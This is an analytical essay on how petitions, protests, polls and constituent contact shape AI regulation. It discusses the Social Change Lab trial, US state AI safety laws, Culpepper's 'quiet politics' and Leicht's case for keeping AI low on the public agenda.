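Social Change Lab used a real petition for AI regulation in its March 2026 trial of British adults. According to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, more than a quarter of the 3,467 participants had signed it by the end. This shows that many people will sign a petition for AI regulation when asked, but not that reading about AI's harms made them sign, because the post gives no signing rate for people who read nothing or for each harm. In the climate megastudy, 19% of people who had only watched the knot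 video said they had signed that study's petition. If Britons are similar, most of those who signed the AI petition might have done so without reading about the harms.

The post treats the trial's willingness scores, which were highest for environmental harm and lowest for extinction, as evidence of what moves people to act. The signatures would be better evidence if someone broke them down by harm, but the trial is probably too small to give a precise answer. If 20% of people sign without any message and a good message adds 3 percentage points, researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and about 26,000 in total to test eight harms against a control group. The climate megastudy was larger, so an experiment of this size is possible, but nobody has yet run one on AI.

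### What real campaigns have counted

Campaigns outside the laboratory count what people do without paying them to pay attention. The numbers for AI are mostly small.

| Campaign | Count |
|---|---|
| Protest in London by PauseAI, which warns of extinction, February 2026 | About 300 people, its biggest to date |
| Petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town | More than 1,800 signatures |
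| Open Rights Group's petition to the British prime minister for AI regulation, September 2026 | 114 signatures of a target of 500 |

The first two figures come from the LessWrong post and the third from Open Rights Group's *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026). The post compares the 300 protesters with the 1,800 signatures and finds the same gap that Social Change Lab found between extinction and harms close to home. But signing a petition takes less effort than spending a day at a protest in London, and petitions draw more people than marches on almost any subject. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in AI development, which warned of losing control of civilization, gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Comparing that letter with the Pennsylvania petition would make extinction look like the stronger cause, which would be just as misleading, since the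 letter was open to the whole world and had famous names on it.

A fair comparison would require knowing how many people each campaign reached. Open Rights Group's 114 signatures would be an excellent result if it emailed its petition to 1,000 people, and a poor one if it emailed 100,000. The form also asks for a street address, and signatures count only after the person confirms them by email, which is more trouble than the pop-up that Hackenburg and colleagues used. Some people who dropped out at that stage will have cared as much as those who finished.

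Counts also can't show what would have happened without the message. People who join a protest about AI were probably worried long before they saw a leaflet. Turnout at Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, a London march planned for December 5, 2026, will have the same limitation. Its organizers list surveillance, copyright, data centers, misinformation and the environment among their reasons, and a head count can't show how many people came for each.

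Campaigns could get better evidence at little cost, because they already send emails. A group with 60,000 subscribers could randomly assign half to receive an appeal about extinction and half an appeal about jobs, with the same link to the same petition. If 1% signed after one appeal and 1.3% after the other, the difference between 300 and 390 signatures would be unlikely to be due to chance. Subscribers already care about AI, so the test would show which appeal mobilizes supporters but would reveal little about how other people respond. To test appeals on a wider audience, a group could randomize its advertisements, as Extinction Rebellion did.

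## Whether AI policy needs a public that ranks AI high

Marches and petitions about AI have mostly been small, and few voters rank AI as a priority. Yet within a year, three American states adopted safety laws for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

| Law | Signed | What large developers must do | AI's place in polls around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days | Below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in the five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues |
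| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Not among the main problems adults listed for AP-NORC |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Pay for annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | 4% first or second in Echelon's poll |

Congress passed no such law, but it also refused to block state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on them, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House then tried and failed to add the ban to a defense bill, according to Massachusetts Democrat Trahan (2026) in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*.

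Legislators will sometimes regulate AI companies without much pressure from voters. Among people who work on AI policy, some think strong laws need a broad public that ranks AI as a high priority, some think a small and active group is enough, and some think the laws would be worse if the public ranked AI higher.

### Why business tends to win on low-priority issues

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that many voters need to rank AI high. When voters rank an issue low, they say, elites and institutions decide it, because politicians risk little by disappointing the public. The strongest organized group on AI is the technology industry, which mostly wants few rules, and politicians will overrule it only if enough voters make AI a priority.

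*Quiet Politics and Business Power*, by the political scientist Culpepper (2011), studies this pattern in the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Many people can lose their jobs in takeovers, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules, so managers largely got to write them. Their influence came more from lobbying and legislators' deference than from campaign donations. In Culpepper's summary, "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

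Legislators and regulators have similar reasons to defer to AI companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says federal agencies have a severe shortage of staff with AI expertise, partly because they can't match private pay. An official who doesn't understand a model has to ask someone who does, and that person often works for the company that built it.

*Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) describes what can happen when the public starts paying attention to an issue. After the Swiss airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, people learned how much failed managers had been earning. Campaigners collected 100,000 signatures to force a national vote on executive pay. Business opposed the proposal, but 67.9% of voters approved it.

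But business can win public fights too. Swiss companies warned that a higher inheritance tax would drive away investment, and voters soundly rejected the tax. German banks persuaded other firms and unions that strict rules on bank capital would make loans scarce, and the European Union loosened the rules. AI companies could make a similar argument about jobs or China. If the public ranked AI higher, it would have a better chance against the companies, but it could still lose.

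The claim that industry dominates is also weaker for AI than for corporate takeovers, because AI companies disagree more than managers did about takeovers. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 and has backed super PACs that want stronger safeguards. Groups other than business can also succeed when the public isn't paying attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) cites Danish unions, which have long made deals this way.

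The state laws fit a modest version of the argument, in which public concern may be enough to get a law passed even if voters don't rank AI high, but not enough to keep companies from softening it. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that much of the industry had fought. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and negotiations with the governor cut the maximum to $1 million. But governors also veto bills on subjects that voters rank high, so these cases don't show that a higher ranking would have saved the stricter versions.

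Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a policy change since 1945. This shows that organized groups can change policy, but not that they needed a broad public to do it, since many may have won quietly, as the managers did.

### What a few letters can do

If organized groups decide issues the public ranks low, people who worry about AI could form one of those groups. This would work only if legislators are unsure what their constituents want and a few letters or calls are enough to change legislators' votes.

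Legislators seem to be unsure what their constituents want. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, pointed out that the analysis did not allow for legislators sharing the results with each other. If they shared them, some of the control group also knew the results, and the comparison may understate the effect.

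However, these legislators received a poll of the whole district rather than messages from its most active residents. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were, probably in part because Republicans contacted them more. The few people who contact politicians can therefore affect what politicians think everyone wants.

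Contact from constituents can also change legislators' votes. In 2011 a coalition in Michigan campaigned for a bill that would make schools adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents of randomly chosen legislators, described the bill, and put those who agreed to speak up through to the legislator's office. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that these legislators were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those who got no calls. The firm aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, and the higher targets had no greater effect.

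*Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews this experiment and an earlier one by Bergan in New Hampshire, where about three emails per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 points. The small size of the districts makes such a large effect more plausible. Each New Hampshire representative has about 3,000 constituents, so three emails is one per thousand constituents. The same rate in a congressional district of about 760,000 people would be 760 emails.

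The post estimates that it takes about 17,000 messages to change the outcome of a vote in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. The second figure is extrapolated from the state experiments because nobody has run such an experiment on Congress. If it is roughly right, a campaign of 19,000 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. That chance might justify the effort for an important enough bill, but it falls far short of letting a small group decide federal policy.

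Sending more messages may not help either. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that legislators no longer treat a full inbox as a sign of public feeling, because a group can now send 10,000 emails for almost the same cost as 100. In a survey of state legislators, the number of messages had no effect on higher-priority issues and a negative effect on lower-priority ones. This largely fits the Michigan findings, where legislators heard from real people on the phone but extra calls did not sway them. A campaign might do better with 50 people who explain their worries in their own words than with 5,000 who send a prewritten message.

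Congressional offices are also more willing to meet donors, according to an experiment by Kalla and Broockman that described people seeking meetings as either donors or ordinary constituents. The donors weren't especially rich or famous, so a small group of AI campaigners who donated might get the same advantage. But their opponents can donate too, and have more money.

Bergan warns that contacting legislators probably matters less on issues that are highly publicized or that divide the parties. AI safety looks promising by that standard, since in 2026 the parties' positions on it were close and few voters ranked AI high. But a strict AI law, unlike a school anti-bullying policy, could cost some of the world's richest firms a great deal of money. No experiment has tested whether a few calls can outweigh opposition from such firms.

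Another obstacle is that few legislators' offices expect AI to be a priority for voters. In the April 2026 survey by Punchbowl News, only 6% of senior staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, and the staff were broadly right about the public. Someone who writes to Congress about AI is therefore likely to reach an office that believes, correctly, that it can ignore her without most voters holding it against them.

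Some campaigners go to politicians directly. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at ControlAI, a group that warns of extinction, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Few voters had to care about AI for that to happen. But a politician risks much less by making a public statement than by voting against an industry, and in September 2026 Open Rights Group was still petitioning the prime minister for AI regulation.

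### What a higher ranking might cost

Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that campaigners should often try to keep AI from becoming a public priority. Once an issue becomes a priority, politicians attach it to whatever people are already angry about. If unemployment rises for unrelated reasons, voters may blame AI, and the pressure for new laws will then depend on the economy rather than on what AI systems can do. Leicht believes that safety rules must be precise to do any good, and that politicians under this pressure write vague ones.

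Leicht's main example is Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who took up AI safety as part of a wider fight against corporations. He calls their bill incoherent and thinks it has almost no chance of passing. He prefers what some call "secret Congress", in which members of both parties strike deals on subjects that get little public attention.

Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright showed in *A Widening Gap* (2008) that Republican and Democratic voters held similar views on global warming in the late 1990s but were far apart ten years later. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula traced much of Republicans' growing skepticism to hearing Democratic politicians argue for action. Views on AI could split in a similar way if Sanders became its best-known critic.

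The split has made climate laws harder to pass and easier to undo. Page and Ruebeck note that one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress in only 16 of the previous 52 years, and that 75% of the laws that passed the Senate since 2011 had the support of at least half of the minority party's members. The Inflation Reduction Act passed in 2022 with only Democratic votes, and three years later a Republican Congress cut many of its clean energy credits without any Democratic votes.

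But climate change divided the parties without ever reaching the top of most voters' lists. The division seems to have come from politicians taking sides, which they can do while the public pays little attention. Keeping AI low on voters' lists would therefore not be enough to prevent a partisan divide. Leicht partly answers this by suggesting that campaign money should also go toward persuading politicians not to raise the subject. That might work for a while, though nobody could have kept the Hugging Face break-in out of the news.

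The evidence so far does not show that talking about AI polarizes people. Battiston and colleagues found that the political statements in their study reduced polarization and lowered support for the more extreme petitions. But real statements would come from known Democrats and Republicans, and voters would react to the party as well as the argument. Data centers, the part of AI that voters care about most, have divided politicians more than voters, since most Republican voters also oppose having one nearby.

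Data centers better fit another part of Leicht's argument, that public attention can settle on a side of AI that has little to do with its worst dangers. In September 2026, as the Senate entered its last week before the midterms, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the election, a weak one on electricity costs. A voter angry about her electricity bill may be satisfied by a law that lowers it but does nothing about the AI models running in data centers.

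Others think this anger can also lead to rules on catastrophe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that everyday grievances may be what gets extinction risk onto the agenda, and that safety advocates should accept less control over the message. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people who care about present harms can also believe in the larger ones. The experiments on extinction headlines suggest this is true of many people, but that doesn't mean they will keep pressing legislators once the present harm is dealt with.

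Keeping AI low on the public agenda also raises a democratic problem, which Leicht admits troubles him. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to work out a solution first and let the public judge it afterwards. This argument is more persuasive if the people negotiating the policy disagree with each other and some of them speak for the public. If they are mostly companies and the officials who rely on them, his proposal resembles what Culpepper described in the takeover fights. Leicht accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, will never pass without public pressure. He also thinks that companies which refuse every compromise give safety advocates good reason to seek that pressure.

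### How legislators read the election

After the midterms, legislators began to act as if voters cared more about AI. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats would introduce many bills on AI and data centers in January 2027. Sanders told CNN that people in the Senate were "beginning to wake up", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

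Trahan cites the votes on data centers, and exit polls in which people called AI a major factor, as proof that the public wants rules. This is weak evidence of why people voted as they did, but a politician who believes it may act on it. Culpepper similarly writes that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention. Policy may depend on how high legislators think the public ranks AI, and that perceived ranking can rise after a dramatic election even if the public's actual ranking has hardly changed.

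Trahan's plans also bear on the worry that data centers will crowd out everything else. In the summer of 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set safety and transparency requirements. She is now adding provisions that would put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, make companies report near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer fails to deal with a catastrophic risk. So at least one legislator is using votes about data centers to argue for rules on catastrophic risk. But she was already working on those rules, and members of Congress who take up AI because of their constituents' electricity bills may not do the same.

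The president could also veto any such bill. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need six Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and 13 to override a veto. An override would also need 31 Republican representatives, based on the seat count of November 6.
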